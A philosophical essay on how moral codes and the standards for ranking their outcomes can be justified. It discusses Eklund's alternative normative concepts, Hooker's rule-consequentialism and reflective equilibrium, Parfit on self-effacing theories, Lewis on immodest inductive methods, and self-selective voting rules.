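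So far, the people who disagree have at least shared their concepts. Believers in the Welfare code and the Priority code both want to know which outcome is better, but give different answers. In *The Normative Pluriverse*, Eklund (2020) restates a problem from his 2017 book *Choosing Normative Concepts* that can arise even when nobody has made a mistake.

He imagines a community whose language is much like English. Its words "good", "right" and "ought" play the same part in decisions as ours, which he calls having the same normative role, but they apply to different things. We can write the community's "ought" as "ought*". Even if we are entirely correct about what we ought to do and its members are entirely correct about what they ought* to do, the two groups will act differently.

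Suppose we ask which of the two concepts should guide us. Presumably we ought to use "ought", but it is just as plausible that we ought* to use "ought*". Any normative word we use to ask this comes from one vocabulary or the other, so we have already taken a side. We could ask a purely descriptive question, such as which concept more people use, but that isn't what we wanted to know.

The same thing could happen with the word "best" in the scheme. Suppose two towns both resolve to adopt the code with the "best" outcome. Northtown has always used the word to mean the outcome with the most total welfare, and Southtown has used it to mean the outcome that is best for the worst-off, so Northtown adopts the Rights code and Southtown adopts the Priority code. Each town has applied the word correctly by its own meaning, and to judge which meaning is better, they will need a meaning of "better".

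This problem arises only if people mean different things by a word such as "right". If utilitarians mean what everyone else means by it, they could simply be mistaken in believing that right acts are those that maximize happiness. Even a concept with a different meaning may pose no threat to ours. Eklund defines "ought+" to cover everything we ought to do except helping someone cross the street on a Thursday, and this gives nobody reason to doubt "ought". A rival concept is a threat only if it could have the same normative role as ours, or at least belong to a system of concepts that guides action as ours does.

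In *Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts*, Eklund (2026) explains that the problem arises for an "ardent realist", who believes both that there are objective facts about what we ought to do and that reality itself favours some acts over others. Someone who holds only the first belief can accept that there are also objective facts about what we ought* to do. The ardent realist has to say what makes some concepts privileged. If "privileged" is a normative word, the other community can have "privileged*". If it is descriptive, we can ask why anyone should be guided by it.

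The ardent realist might say that rival concepts are impossible because a word's normative role fixes what it refers to. Eklund doubts this, and adds that a community with concepts too unlike ours to match up one by one would raise a similar problem. McPherson (2018), in *Ardent Realism without Referential Normativity*, argues that the claim that role fixes reference does nothing to secure ardent realism, and that the ardent realist can answer the challenge without it. Eklund still doubts that there is a reasonable way out, and says he may himself think there is no further question about which concept to use.

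Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, thinks a question does remain, but not one about facts. He grants the philosopher Timothy Williamson's view that there are objective truths about what we ought to do and that we know many of them. Suppose we know that we ought to kill one person to save five, but there is also a property "ought-twin", and we ought-twin not to kill the one. We still have to decide whether to do what we ought to do or what we ought-twin to do.

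A defender of Williamson might reply that "ought" picks out a more natural property, one that corresponds to a real division in the world. Clarke-Doane answers with an example of Eklund's. If one community's word "tasty" happened to pick out a more natural property than another's, because its members liked food containing a particular chemical element, that wouldn't give them better taste. The defender might also say that knowing what we ought to do simply *settles* what to do. If settling is a factual relation, Clarke-Doane says, there is a settling-twin relation too, so the regress continues. If it is a practical commitment, the regress stops, but knowledge isn't what stops it.

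Eklund objected to an earlier version of Clarke-Doane's argument that if there is a question of "what to do", there may also be one of "what to do*". The objection can be avoided only if answering the first question means making a decision. But then it is hard to see what the argument adds to the familiar point that people can know what they ought to do without being motivated to do it. Clarke-Doane insists that his argument concerns deliberation, not motivation. On either reading, a society could know that one outcome ranking was correct and still have to decide whether to use it.

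### What the argument rules out

If every step of Copp's argument except the first works for moral codes, then no ranking of standards can make total welfare the right way to judge outcomes. The ranking would rely either on total welfare itself or on another standard whose authority needed explaining. To conclude that no standard is right, we would also need the premise that only a ranking can give a standard authority, which McLeod and Baker reject. Eklund's problem doesn't show that no standard is right either, since it leaves facts about what we ought to do in place and challenges only the idea that they are privileged over facts about what we ought* to do.

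A believer in the Priority code may be right that the position of the worst-off matters most, even if her neighbours are unconvinced. But she can't show them that she is right by citing a ranking that puts her standard first, unless they already accept that ranking. Otherwise she will have to find another kind of argument, or support her standard without one, as Tiffany thinks everyone eventually must.

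## How do rule-consequentialists justify the ranking they use?

Rule-consequentialists state their ranking, use it to select a code, and then defend the result without appealing to a higher standard. The best-known recent version is Brad Hooker's. In *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism*, he holds that wrongness depends on the code of rules that would have the greatest expected value if the overwhelming majority of people everywhere, in each new generation, internalised it. He measures value by well-being, with some priority for the worst-off.

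Internalising a rule means making it part of one's character. Someone who has internalised a rule against lying is disposed to tell the truth, feels guilty when she lies, resents other people's lies, and believes these reactions are justified. If two codes tie, Hooker prefers the one closer to conventional morality, because social change tends to have unexpected bad effects and a bigger change could have more of them.

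Hooker says that the rules of the code with the best outcome determine which acts are wrong, even in a society that has never adopted it. This goes further than advising people to adopt that code.

### Facts and moral inputs

Evidence can settle some parts of this criterion but not others.

| Part of the criterion | Empirical question | Moral question |
|---|---|---|
| Overwhelming majority | What happens at each level of acceptance? | At which level should we judge a code? |
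| New generations | How hard is it to teach the code to children? | Should we ignore the cost of changing adults' minds? |
| Expected value | How likely is each outcome? | Should we judge by expected or actual results? |
| Well-being | How do people fare? | What is well-being, and does anything else count? |
| Priority for the worst-off | Who is worst off, and by how much? | How much more does their well-being count? |

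The burden of teaching a code can change which code ranks highest. In an example from Hooker's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on rule-consequentialism, a simple Code A has an expected value of *n* once people have accepted it, and a more demanding Code B has *n* + 5. Getting people to internalise the codes subtracts 1 from A's value and 7 from B's, so A ranks higher, with *n* − 1 against *n* − 2. Hooker also counts effects of accepting a code that don't come from people's actions. If the only way to make people completely impartial is to weaken their love for family and friends, a code that requires complete impartiality loses value even if everyone obeys it.

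The facts about how hard a code is to teach don't settle which teaching efforts should count in ranking it. Hooker counts the effort of teaching children who have no moral code yet, and ignores the effort of getting adults to give one up. Suppose a society has taught its members that women should be subservient to men. Changing their minds would take a lot of effort, and counting it would weigh against a non-sexist code. Hooker excludes it because sexist rules are unjustifiable. But the comparison of codes was supposed to tell us which rules are justifiable, so this reason assumes part of the answer. It would be safer to say that existing moral attitudes never count, whether they are good or bad, and the criterion does treat them all alike. Even then, the imagined children need teachers. If the teachers already hold the ideal code, we need to explain how they acquired it, and if they don't,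 we again face the effort of changing adults' minds.

Hooker considers an overwhelming majority rather than everyone because a society in which everybody accepted and obeyed the rules would not need rules about punishment. He suggests about 90 per cent, and concedes that any exact figure is somewhat arbitrary. Holly Smith points out that the result also depends on what the remaining 10 per cent believe. A code may work well if they hold slightly different rules but badly if they reject most of it.

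To calculate expected value, we multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability on the available evidence and add the results. Hooker prefers expected to actual value because of a view about blame. He imagines a society that relaxes its sexual rules to allow consenting adults more pleasure, and then a terrible disease unexpectedly spreads. It would be unreasonable to blame people for following rules whose bad effects they could not have foreseen. Since Hooker thinks that wrongness and blame go together, he concludes that wrongness depends on expected value too. He therefore relies partly on a moral conviction about blame when he chooses how to score the codes.

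Some consequentialists also count justice or respect for rights as part of a good outcome. Hooker objects that a theory which presupposes the importance of rights can't explain it. He therefore builds less moral content into his own ranking than he could, and derives rules against lying and stealing from the comparison of codes rather than assuming them.

The ranking does depend on well-being and priority, however. Philosophers disagree about whether well-being consists in pleasure, in the fulfilment of desires, or in a list of goods such as friendship and knowledge. "Some priority" is also vague. A unit of benefit to the worst-off might count four, ten or twenty times as much as one to the best-off, and Hooker admits that it is difficult to choose a figure without being arbitrary. He even regards it as unresolved whether the worst-off should have priority at all.

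This matters to the society choosing among the Welfare, Priority and Rights codes. Suppose the predictions already include the burden of teaching each code, and the total includes the welfare of the worst-off.

| Weight on the worst-off | Welfare code | Priority code | Rights code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 70 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 105 |
| 3 | 110 | 130 | 110 |

The Rights code ranks first if the weight is below 2.2, and the Priority code ranks first if it is above. Hooker's criterion rules out the Welfare code at every weight, but it doesn't determine which of the other two is better until someone specifies the weight.

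### Choosing whole theories

Nilekani allows a much wider range of candidates, which he calls "first-order theories". These are any ways of deciding what to do, including sets of rules, patterns of virtue and act-consequentialism, the view that the right act is always the one with the best consequences. A "second-order theory" evaluates first-order theories, but people don't consult it when they act. For example, someone who has promised to help a friend should help because she promised, although the reason for having a practice of promising may be that it makes the world better. The second-order theory can also recommend several first-order theories at once, perhaps one for large public decisions and another for dealings with friends.

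Hooker asks what would happen if nearly everyone internalised a code. Nilekani instead tells each person to adopt the theory that would have the best consequences if *she* adopted it. He expects the two approaches to give similar recommendations, because people are psychologically alike and because anyone who internalises a principle encourages others to follow it.

Nilekani also considers how far people would comply with a theory. One that would work very well if everyone obeyed it scores badly if nobody would, and a demanding theory that people often break may still do more good than an easy one they always keep. Hooker is reluctant to design rules around expected failures because he finds it counterintuitive that our tendency to fall short should change what is right or wrong.

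All of this affects the predictions but does not settle the ranking, because Nilekani offers no theory of the good. He points out that people often defend consequentialism without deciding what is good, and he acknowledges in his conclusion that a complete theory would need "a developed theory of the Good".

Nilekani does say that consequences should count impartially, and that the world needs enough of some valuable things, such as friendship, rather than as much of them as possible. But neither point helps us rank the three codes. Rankings by total welfare, by the position of the worst-off and by the number of rights violations are all impartial, because none of them depends on who in particular gains or suffers. His theory therefore recommends the Rights code if we add one account of the good and the Priority code if we add another.

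The gap weakens one of his main claims, that a second-order theory can determine without arbitrariness how much morality may demand of us. In the example, how much the better-off must give up depends on whether raising the worst-off from 5 to 30 is worth a fall in the total from 100 to 70. We can't answer that without saying what makes an outcome good.

### The incoherence objection

Hooker does say what makes an outcome good, and this exposes him to a different objection. If well-being is what matters, why follow a rule when breaking it would produce more well-being?

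Rajczi's *On the Incoherence Objection to Rule-Consequentialism* includes J. J. C. Smart's example of a man on a desert island who promises a dying friend that he will give the friend's fortune to a jockey club. After his rescue, he realises that a hospital would do more good with the money. Card's *Inconsistency and the Theoretical Commitments of Hooker's Rule-Consequentialism* (2007) uses the case of a judge who could prevent a riot by convicting an innocent person. The ideal code presumably requires the man to keep his promise and the judge to acquit. Bernard Williams thought it would be "pure irrationality" to obey a rule after seeing that breaking it would be more useful.

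A rule-consequentialist could add an exception for every case where breaking a rule would produce a better outcome, but then the rules would require exactly what act-consequentialism requires and would be pointless. *On Good People* (Jenkins 2014) describes this as a dilemma in which the theory collapses into act-consequentialism if the agent should break the rule, and the agent seems to have incoherent motives if she should keep it.

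Hooker avoids the collapse by arguing that people who internalise rules full of exceptions are tempted to find an exception whenever it suits them, and their neighbours stop relying on their promises. The ideal code would include a rule to prevent disasters even if that means breaking other rules, but that rule doesn't apply when the gain is small. So the man still has to pay the jockey club, and the charge of incoherence remains.

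Hooker responds by denying that rule-consequentialists are committed to maximising the good. Their theory claims only that we should select rules by their consequences and that those rules determine which acts are wrong. Its followers don't need a commitment to maximising the good either. Hooker describes Sue, whose strongest moral motive is to act in ways she can defend impartially. She thinks that following impartially justified rules meets this standard, and that rule-consequentialism best explains which rules are impartially justified. If Sue had made the promise on the island, she could pay the jockey club without acting against any of her aims.

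This reply removes the contradiction, but it also removes the most obvious reason for ranking codes by well-being. Someone who wants above all to produce as much good as possible has a clear reason to judge codes that way, but Sue needs a different one. Law (1999) accepts that dropping the commitment to maximise escapes the original dilemma, but argues that it leaves the theory hard to motivate and justify.

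Rajczi agrees that Hooker has answered the usual objection, but raises another about moral reasons. Suppose one act would produce more good than the act the rules require. If calling something good implies that we have reason to promote it, and more of it is better, then we seem to have most moral reason to do the first act, even though the rules forbid it.

A rule-consequentialist could reply that there are other moral reasons besides well-being, or that moral reasons don't come from goodness at all. Both replies are consistent, but neither explains why well-being should decide between codes when it doesn't decide between acts. Rajczi concludes that the problem is serious but not fatal, and that we have to weigh it against the problems of rival theories.

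### Testing the ranking against moral convictions

Hooker thinks the best argument for his theory is that it does better than its rivals at matching our moral convictions and tying them together, and that it helps us where we disagree or are unsure. He is using a method called reflective equilibrium, a name that John Rawls made famous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* defines the term as the end-point of a process in which we reflect on our beliefs about some subject and revise them. Applied to rule-consequentialism, the process goes roughly like this:

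1. Collect the moral judgments that we still hold with confidence after thinking about them, such as that it is wrong to torture people for fun.
2. Propose a general principle that might explain them. Here it is Hooker's criterion, including its ranking.
3. Work out what the principle implies. This takes predictions about which code would do best, and then a check of what that code requires in particular cases.
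4. Where the principle and a judgment conflict, revise whichever is less credible.
5. Repeat until nothing more needs to change.

In step 4, a judgment about a case can defeat a principle. Hooker argues against satisficing with an example adapted from Tim Mulgan. Suppose I can press one button that saves fifty people from terrible pain, or another that saves only forty-nine of them, and I can press either without any sacrifice. Saving forty-nine is presumably good enough, so satisficing permits me to press the second button. Most people are sure that this would be wrong, and Hooker rejects satisficing.

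A principle can also override a moral judgment. Nilekani compares moral intuitions to experimental results, which a theory has to account for but which we can reinterpret or reject. He thinks our intuitions about how much we must sacrifice for others are especially unreliable, and he would let a good theory correct them.

Critics have complained that the method of reflective equilibrium is too vague to assess. In *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, Beisbart, Betz and Brun respond with a formal model containing a person's commitments and a theory meant to systematise them. The model shows that philosophers can state the idea of mutual adjustment exactly, though a precise procedure can still start from bad commitments.

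Other arguments for rule-consequentialism may depend on the same method. In *Rule-consequentialism's essence and rationale*, Hooker (2026) also considers arguments from contractualism and from the idea that morality is a social practice with a consequentialist purpose. But he has argued that this idea about morality's purpose needs support from its fit with our considered moral judgments. If so, the ranking ultimately depends on those judgments.

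### Is the circle harmless?

If our moral convictions were beyond revision, they would be a master code, and the ranking would only put them in order. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers take reflective equilibrium to give no group of beliefs this privileged position. Hooker comes close to making an exception when he says that no theory could earn enough confidence to outweigh a conviction such as the one about torture. But a few unrevisable convictions like this don't select a code, because nearly every serious candidate satisfies them.

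Nelson Goodman introduced the method of reflective equilibrium in the 1950s to justify rules of logic. We justify an inference by showing that it follows the rules, and we justify the rules by showing that they permit the inferences we accept. The reference article *Reflective Equilibrium* quotes his admission that this "looks flagrantly circular". Goodman thought the circle was virtuous because we can give up a rule that permits an unacceptable inference, or an inference that breaks a rule we are unwilling to change.

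The same is arguably true of ethics. People who think that a judge must never convict an innocent person didn't usually reach that view by comparing the expected value of legal codes. Their view is at least partly independent of the ranking, so the ranking could conflict with it. Critics of rule-consequentialism have looked for such conflicts. Tom Carson argued that the theory is extremely demanding in the real world, and Mulgan argued that it has unacceptable implications in other possible worlds. Whether or not they are right, nothing guarantees that the code with the most expected well-being will forbid what we are sure is wrong. There was no similar risk when the society judged standards by total welfare, because total welfare was certain to come first.

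This independence may be worth little if the convictions are unreliable. Szutta (2013), in *Metoda refleksyjnej równowagi. Część II*, defends reflective equilibrium against the objection that considered judgments merely reflect culture and bias, and that arranging them into a coherent system makes them no more credible. Using only the judgments we feel confident about, as a precaution, can make the problem worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone with far-right commitments who still feels some pull towards equality and liberty. If he sets aside the judgments he is unsure of, he may lose the ones that could have changed his mind.

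People also don't all start with the same convictions. Suppose one member of the society is sure that it is wrong to leave anyone at 5 when they could be at 30, and another is sure that it is wrong to give up 30 per cent of total welfare to achieve this. The first can weight the worst-off's welfare by 3, which selects the Priority code, and the second can weight it by 1, which selects the Rights code. Each code fits the convictions of the person who chose the weight, so both people have reached equilibrium. Since they agree on every prediction, further research into the codes' effects won't resolve their disagreement.

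Hooker's support for giving the worst-off priority has a similar structure. In *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism*, he compares a code that produces more total well-being with one that distributes well-being more equally, and observes that many people find priority more plausible when they consider this choice. Their preference between the outcomes supports a ranking, and the ranking then favours the outcome they preferred. There is nothing wrong with setting a weight in this way, but the ranking's agreement with the preference used to set it is not evidence that the ranking is correct.

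People who share all their convictions may still disagree about which kinds of conviction to trust. McPherson notes in *The methodological irrelevance of reflective equilibrium* that standard forms of consequentialism are much easier to defend if plausible general principles take precedence over judgments about particular cases. The general principles are also open to dispute. *The Failure of Hooker's Argument for Rule Consequentialism* rejects Hooker's claim to begin from an attractive idea about morality, arguing that the same way of reasoning is clearly unattractive outside morality.

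The method can even divide rule-consequentialists. Hooker wants the theory to endorse the same code for Michigan and Mississippi in the 1960s, although the two states had different moral traditions. Jenkins argues that those who rely on reflective equilibrium have good reason to allow different codes for different societies, because this could make some people better off and nobody worse off. Each can appeal to a widely shared conviction.

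Hooker says that fitting our beliefs doesn't make a moral theory true, because the beliefs may be mistaken, but that a serious lack of fit makes the theory less justified *to us*. This kind of circularity is acceptable for Sue, who wants to understand and organise what she already believes. But it gives her much less to say to a believer in the Priority code who starts from different convictions and has organised them equally well.

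### Signs that the test is doing real work

We can test whether the ranking contributes anything by seeing whether its supporters would change their minds because of it. Suppose psychologists discovered an easy way to teach children to care about strangers almost as much as about their families, without weakening their love for anyone. The code with the greatest expected value would probably then require much larger sacrifices than most people now think reasonable. If rule-consequentialists accepted those sacrifices, they would be using the ranking to correct a conviction. But if they adjusted the ranking until the old code ranked first again, that would show they had been fitting the ranking to their convictions from the start.

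Nilekani offers some evidence that such corrections happen. His theory leads him to hold that we should choose our standards of blame by the consequences of adopting them, and he admits that this requires a real change in how we assign blame. But he reports that the theory never leads him to a conclusion he finds unacceptable. That might mean the theory is correct, or that he would have modified any version that led to one.

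Nilekani remarks that a good philosopher can adapt almost any theory to escape criticism. Hooker's criterion has several adjustable parts, including the level of acceptance and the weight on the worst-off. A fairer test would fix these parts using one set of cases, then derive the code's verdicts on different cases. If those verdicts matched judgments that people had written down beforehand, it would be hard to attribute the match to adjustment.

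It would also help to know whether people who start with very different weights converge. The two members of the society who weighted the worst-off by 3 and by 1 might each work through many other cases and settle on weights near 2. If people from very different cultures also converged, they would be less likely to be only repeating what they were brought up to believe. If everyone kept the weights they started with, their original convictions would have determined which code was chosen.

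## Can a moral code be chosen because it recommends itself?

Hooker settles on one ranking of outcomes and applies it to every code. Someone who doesn't want to take sides in this way could instead test each code by its own standard, and reject it if, by that standard, adopting a rival code would have a better outcome. The codes that remained would be self-endorsing.

The proposal has some appeal, because a code that fails the test fails by a standard its own supporters accept. Copp was right to give no weight to a standard's ranking of itself, but a code can still fail this test, since its outcome depends on how people behave once they adopt it.

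In the example of the three codes, the Priority code and the Rights code each rank their own outcome first, so both endorse themselves. The Welfare code ranks its own total of 90 below the Rights code's 100, so it fails the test. The society cannot use the test to choose between the two codes that remain.

### Letting the chosen code judge the next round

We could repeat the comparison, using the winner of each round to rank the outcomes in the next. A society that starts with the Welfare code moves to the Rights code in the first round and stays there. A society that starts with the Rights code or the Priority code keeps the code it has. The Rights and Priority codes are therefore both stable, and which one a society ends up with depends on the code it starts with.

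Two of the three starting points lead to the Rights code, but this is a weak reason to prefer it. Suppose we list two more versions of the Priority code, which define the worst-off slightly differently and both recommend the original. Three of the five starting points now lead to the Priority code, although the original codes and their outcomes have not changed.

Sometimes no code endorses itself. Suppose Code A values wealth and Code B values leisure, with these outcomes:

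| Code adopted | Wealth | Leisure |
|---|---|---|
| Code A (values wealth) | 5 | 8 |
| Code B (values leisure) | 9 | 3 |

Perhaps people who value wealth (Code A) hoard their money, so there is little work for anyone to do, while people who value leisure (Code B) spend all their time building labour-saving machines that make everyone rich. Code A then recommends Code B, which brings more wealth, and Code B recommends Code A, which brings more leisure. A society that always adopted the code its current one recommends would switch back and forth forever.

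If each of three moral codes recommends exactly one of the three, there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible patterns of recommendation. Exactly one code recommends itself in 12 of them, two or three do in 7, and none does in 8. So choosing the code that recommends itself may produce a single answer, but it isn't guaranteed to.

Repeating the comparison can also lead people to a code that is worse by the standard they started with. Suppose the Prevention code, which would lead to only 3 rights violations, would also reduce total welfare to 60. The Welfare code recommends the Rights code, and the Rights code, if it ranks outcomes by the number of violations, then recommends the Prevention code. A supporter of the Welfare code who switched to the Rights code to get 100 units of welfare would end up with 60. If she could foresee this, she would do better to keep the Welfare code and its 90 units, even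 though that code ranks the Rights code's outcome above its own.

### Theories that recommend disbelief in themselves

The test assumes that a code is flawed if it recommends a rival. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) argues that such a code need not be flawed. His first example is the Self-interest Theory, which holds that each person has most reason to do whatever would be best for himself.

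A man's car breaks down in a desert at midnight. He never does what he believes would be worse for him. He offers the only passing driver a large reward for a lift, but he can pay it only when they reach his home. By then, paying would be worse for him, and he can't lie convincingly, so the driver realises that he won't pay and leaves him in the desert. He would have been better off if he were trustworthy. Suppose he could become trustworthy only by believing that it is rational to keep promises even when doing so is worse for him. By the Self-interest Theory, he then has most reason to acquire this belief, even though it contradicts the theory. If, by the Self-interest Theory, everyone had most reason to believe some other theory, the Self-interest Theory would be self-effacing.

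Parfit argues that the Self-interest Theory can't support the belief about promises. If the theory is true, the belief is false, because they contradict each other, and if the theory is false, it can't support anything. The same reasoning applies to moral codes. If the Welfare code is true, the Rights code is mistaken wherever the two conflict. If the Welfare code is false, the fact that the Rights code's outcome is better by the Welfare code's standard is no evidence for the Rights code. So even when the repeated comparison settles on one code, that is no reason to think the code is true.

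For readers who aren't convinced, Parfit adds a story about two people on an island. One has a bomb and always carries out his threats, so he can force the other to work for him. The captive frees himself by becoming someone who ignores threats and believes it is always rational to do so, which makes threatening him pointless. But one day the man with the bomb forgets this and demands a coconut, the captive refuses, and both die. The captive was rational to acquire the belief, because it was very likely to end his slavery, but he was still irrational to refuse the coconut.

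Recommending belief in a rival doesn't count against a theory either. Parfit writes that "to be self-effacing is not to be self-defeating," because people who give up the Self-interest Theory because it tells them to are better off. He imagines that Satan knows which moral theory is best and ensures that believing it has bad effects by the theory's own measure. If the best theory forbids deceit and coercion, for instance, Satan makes its believers more deceitful and coercive. It would then be better if people didn't believe the best theory, but it would still be the best. A society that kept only codes that recommend themselves could therefore reject the best one.

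Ordinary events can also change which codes endorse themselves. Suppose someone invents a cheap and perfect lock. People who live by the Welfare code no longer waste effort protecting themselves from each other, so their total rises from 90 to 105 and the code now endorses itself. Since a lock can't make a moral code true, endorsing itself can't be what makes a code true.

### When self-effacement might matter

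Parfit is defending theories that are *indirectly* self-defeating, meaning that people achieve a theory's aims less well because they try to achieve them. A theory is *directly* self-defeating if people achieve its aims less well by successfully following it. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two suspects each serve one year in prison if both stay silent and seven years if both betray each other. If only one betrays the other, the betrayer goes free and the other serves ten years. Each does better by betraying, whatever the other does, so two people who follow the Self-interest Theory perfectly will serve seven years each instead of one.

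Parfit thinks that direct self-defeat might refute a moral theory. Fullhart (2023) argues in *Embracing self-defeat in normative theory* that it is no reason to reject a theory, since a directly self-defeating theory can still be consistent and guide action. *On Indirectly Self-defeating Moral Theories* (2008) disputes Parfit's view that there is nothing necessarily wrong with indirect self-defeat. The Welfare code's problem in the example is mostly indirect, because people lose welfare by guarding against what their neighbours are disposed to do.

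Parfit also allows that a moral theory may have to recommend itself if morality is a social product. On some such views, an acceptable theory must meet what John Rawls called the publicity condition, which requires that everyone ought to accept the theory and publicly acknowledge it to each other. A self-effacing theory can't meet this condition. Parfit leaves open whether these views are right. *Rejecting the Publicity Condition* (Eggleston 2013) argues that the condition is question-begging and unreasonably demanding. So a society that rejects self-effacing codes on this ground relies on a disputed view about what morality is.

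Giving up a code on its own advice also raises a more practical worry. Suppose consequentialists, who want outcomes to be as good as possible, make everyone believe an improved version of ordinary morality and forget why they did so. If that morality later began to increase the risk of nuclear war, nobody would see this as a reason to revise it. Parfit therefore thinks consequentialism is unlikely to recommend that everyone abandon consequentialism. He suggests that a few people should continue to believe it and keep evidence of how the others acquired their beliefs. A society that replaced the Welfare code with the Rights code would face a similar danger, because people who cared only about violations would have no reason to keep checking that total welfare was still 100.

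Whether a code endorses itself also depends on who would adopt it. Venkatesh, in *Is act-consequentialism self-effacing?* (2021), uses an example from Fred Feldman. A child falls through the ice on a pond, and adults are standing at equal distances around the edge. If one adult goes to help, the child will survive, but if two go, the ice will break under them. An adult who knows that nobody else will go ought to go, even though it would be a disaster if everyone did.

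Venkatesh thinks accepting act-consequentialism may be similar. If everyone accepted it, trust and friendship might disappear. But if only one politician accepted it, and was willing to break promises to get into office and reduce poverty, the damage to trust would be small and the benefits could be large. The theory could then recommend itself to her but not to her society. Venkatesh finds this odd, because society would be discouraging its members from accepting a morality that each of them ought to accept.

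He also points out that every plausible moral theory is self-effacing in some circumstances. If Satan threatened to cause enormous suffering unless certain people gave up a theory, any plausible theory would require them to give it up. If we rejected codes for being self-effacing in even one possible situation, we would have to reject every plausible code. The test therefore has to specify a situation and a group of people, and the result may change if either changes.

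### Methods that have to favour themselves

The philosopher David Lewis, in *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971), examined a similar problem about learning from evidence. An inductive method is a rule for how strongly to believe something given the evidence. We want to use the most accurate method, but we need a method to estimate each one's accuracy, and different methods can give different estimates. Lewis compares this to choosing among consumer magazines that rank each other. We would have to choose a magazine before finding out which one to read.

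Lewis calls a method immodest if, by its own estimate, no rival is more accurate. If we trusted a method that rated a rival higher, we should switch to that rival, and keep switching until we reached an immodest method. So we can have stable trust only in an immodest method. *Spielman and Lewis on Inductive Immodesty*, a later note by Lewis, gives the same reason for requiring immodesty.

But immodesty isn't enough to make a method trustworthy, because it is, as Lewis puts it, "too easy to come by." He borrows the example of a fortune-teller who looks into her crystal ball to find out whether it is reliable and sees the answer "Yes".

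A moral code can recommend itself just as easily. An Obedience code, for example, could give people arbitrary commands and rank outcomes by how many people obey them. People will usually obey the commands more often if their society has adopted the code, so the code will nearly always recommend itself, whatever the commands are. The test would keep this code and reject the Welfare code for falling 10 units short of a rival.

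Lewis also found that the test can select exactly one method and still give a bad answer. He considered a family of methods that Rudolf Carnap had studied. Suppose we are drawing balls from an urn that contains only red and black ones. These methods estimate the probability that the next ball is red as

(red balls seen + λ/2) / (all balls seen + λ),

where a higher λ makes the method more cautious. After we have seen one red ball, the probability is 2/3 if λ is 2, and 1 if λ is 0. Lewis proved that, under one of Carnap's ways of measuring accuracy, exactly one value of λ is immodest for any given sample. Unfortunately, that value is 0 whenever the sample is empty or contains only one colour. So the only method that passes the test would make us *certain*, after seeing a single red ball, that the next one will be red.

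Lewis still thought that a good method must be immodest, and suggested reconsidering other assumptions, such as the measure of accuracy. Stephen Spielman then proposed ignoring a method's accuracy in circumstances that the evidence has already ruled out. He proved that with this change every method in the family is immodest on any evidence, whereas only one had passed the test before.

Adam Elga argues that some methods must recommend themselves over their rivals to avoid contradicting themselves. In *How to Disagree about How to Disagree*, a chapter of Feldman and Warfield's *Disagreement* (2010), he imagines that *Consumer Reports* tells its readers to buy only toaster X, and also to follow a rival magazine, *Smart Shopper*, which tells them to buy only toaster Y. Readers can't do both. If *Consumer Reports* rates magazines as well as toasters, it has to rate itself above any magazine that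 disagrees with it. If a reader complained that the editors always ranked their own magazine first, the editors could reply that any other ranking would contradict their advice about toasters.

Elga applies the argument to any *fundamental* method, meaning one that no other method governs or evaluates. He focuses on the view that we should always move towards the opinion of a respected person who disagrees with us. If such a person rejects this view, the view requires us to become less confident in it. Elga concludes that the view is incoherent unless it makes an exception for disagreements about disagreement. Aleks Knoks responds with a formal model of this kind of reasoning and argues that its recommendations are not really inconsistent.

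If Elga is right, a fundamental method must favour itself to be coherent. This applies to bad methods as much as good ones, so a method's favouring itself is no evidence that it is correct.

A self-effacing moral code differs from *Consumer Reports* because its recommendations, which may seem to conflict, are about different things. The Welfare code requires people to break a promise whenever that would increase total welfare, which is a recommendation about what to do. It also recommends adopting the Rights code, which may forbid breaking the promise, but that recommendation is about what kind of person to become.

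Parfit gives an example in which someone ought to do something that he knows will lead him to act wrongly. A criminal threatens to kill a man's children unless the man lets himself be filmed in an obscene act. The man knows that the criminal will later use the film to blackmail him into committing minor crimes, and that he will commit them to save his career. He ought to agree to be filmed, because this will save his children, but it will still be wrong for him to commit the crimes.

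Elga's point does apply to the standard a code uses to compare outcomes. Someone who recommends the Rights code because it would produce the most total welfare can't consistently add that total welfare is the wrong way to compare outcomes. So anyone who judges by a code has to accept its standard, even if people's adopting a rival code would produce better outcomes by that standard.

### Voting rules that select themselves

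Economists have proved exact results about self-recommendation for voting rules. A society about to vote on policies may first have to choose a voting rule. If people care only about which policy wins, each person will prefer the rule that selects the policy she likes better. The society can therefore vote on the rules too, and a rule is self-selective if it selects itself when used for that vote.

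Koray (2000), in *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorems*, considers rules with two modest properties. A *unanimous* rule selects any option that everyone ranks first. A *neutral* rule's choice doesn't depend on the names of the options. Koray proved that a rule with both properties must be dictatorial if it always selects itself, whatever people prefer and whichever other neutral rules are available. A dictatorial rule always selects one particular person's favourite option, so it selects itself because no other rule could give that person a better outcome by their own ranking.

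Passing this test is clearly no sign of a good voting rule. Koray and Slinko (2006), in *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions*, mention an even stranger rule that passes, which always selects whatever one particular person likes *least*. He dislikes the results of this rule more than those of any other, so it selects itself. (The rule isn't unanimous, so it is not a counterexample to Koray's theorem.)

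Koray's test allows any number of rules to compete at once, but countries usually decide between keeping their current rule and adopting one alternative. In 1993, for instance, 53.6 per cent of voters in New Zealand chose to replace first-past-the-post. *Binary Self-Selective Voting Rules* (2025) shows that any neutral rule that always selects itself against one rival also does so against many, so even in two-way contests, dictatorships are the only unanimous and neutral rules that are certain to survive.

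The paper gives an example with five voters and four options:

| Voters | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | x | y | z | w |
| 4 and 5 | y | z | w | x |

The plurality rule selects the option with the most first places, which is x. The Borda count gives an option 4 points for each first place, 3 for each second, 2 for each third and 1 for each fourth. It selects y, which has 17 points to x's 14.

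Suppose the society now uses the Borda count to choose between these two rules. Voters 1, 2 and 3 prefer x to y, so they rank plurality first. Voters 4 and 5 prefer y, so they rank the Borda count first. With only two options, a first place is worth 2 points and a second place 1. Plurality gets 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8 points and the Borda count gets 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7, so the society votes to replace the Borda count with plurality.

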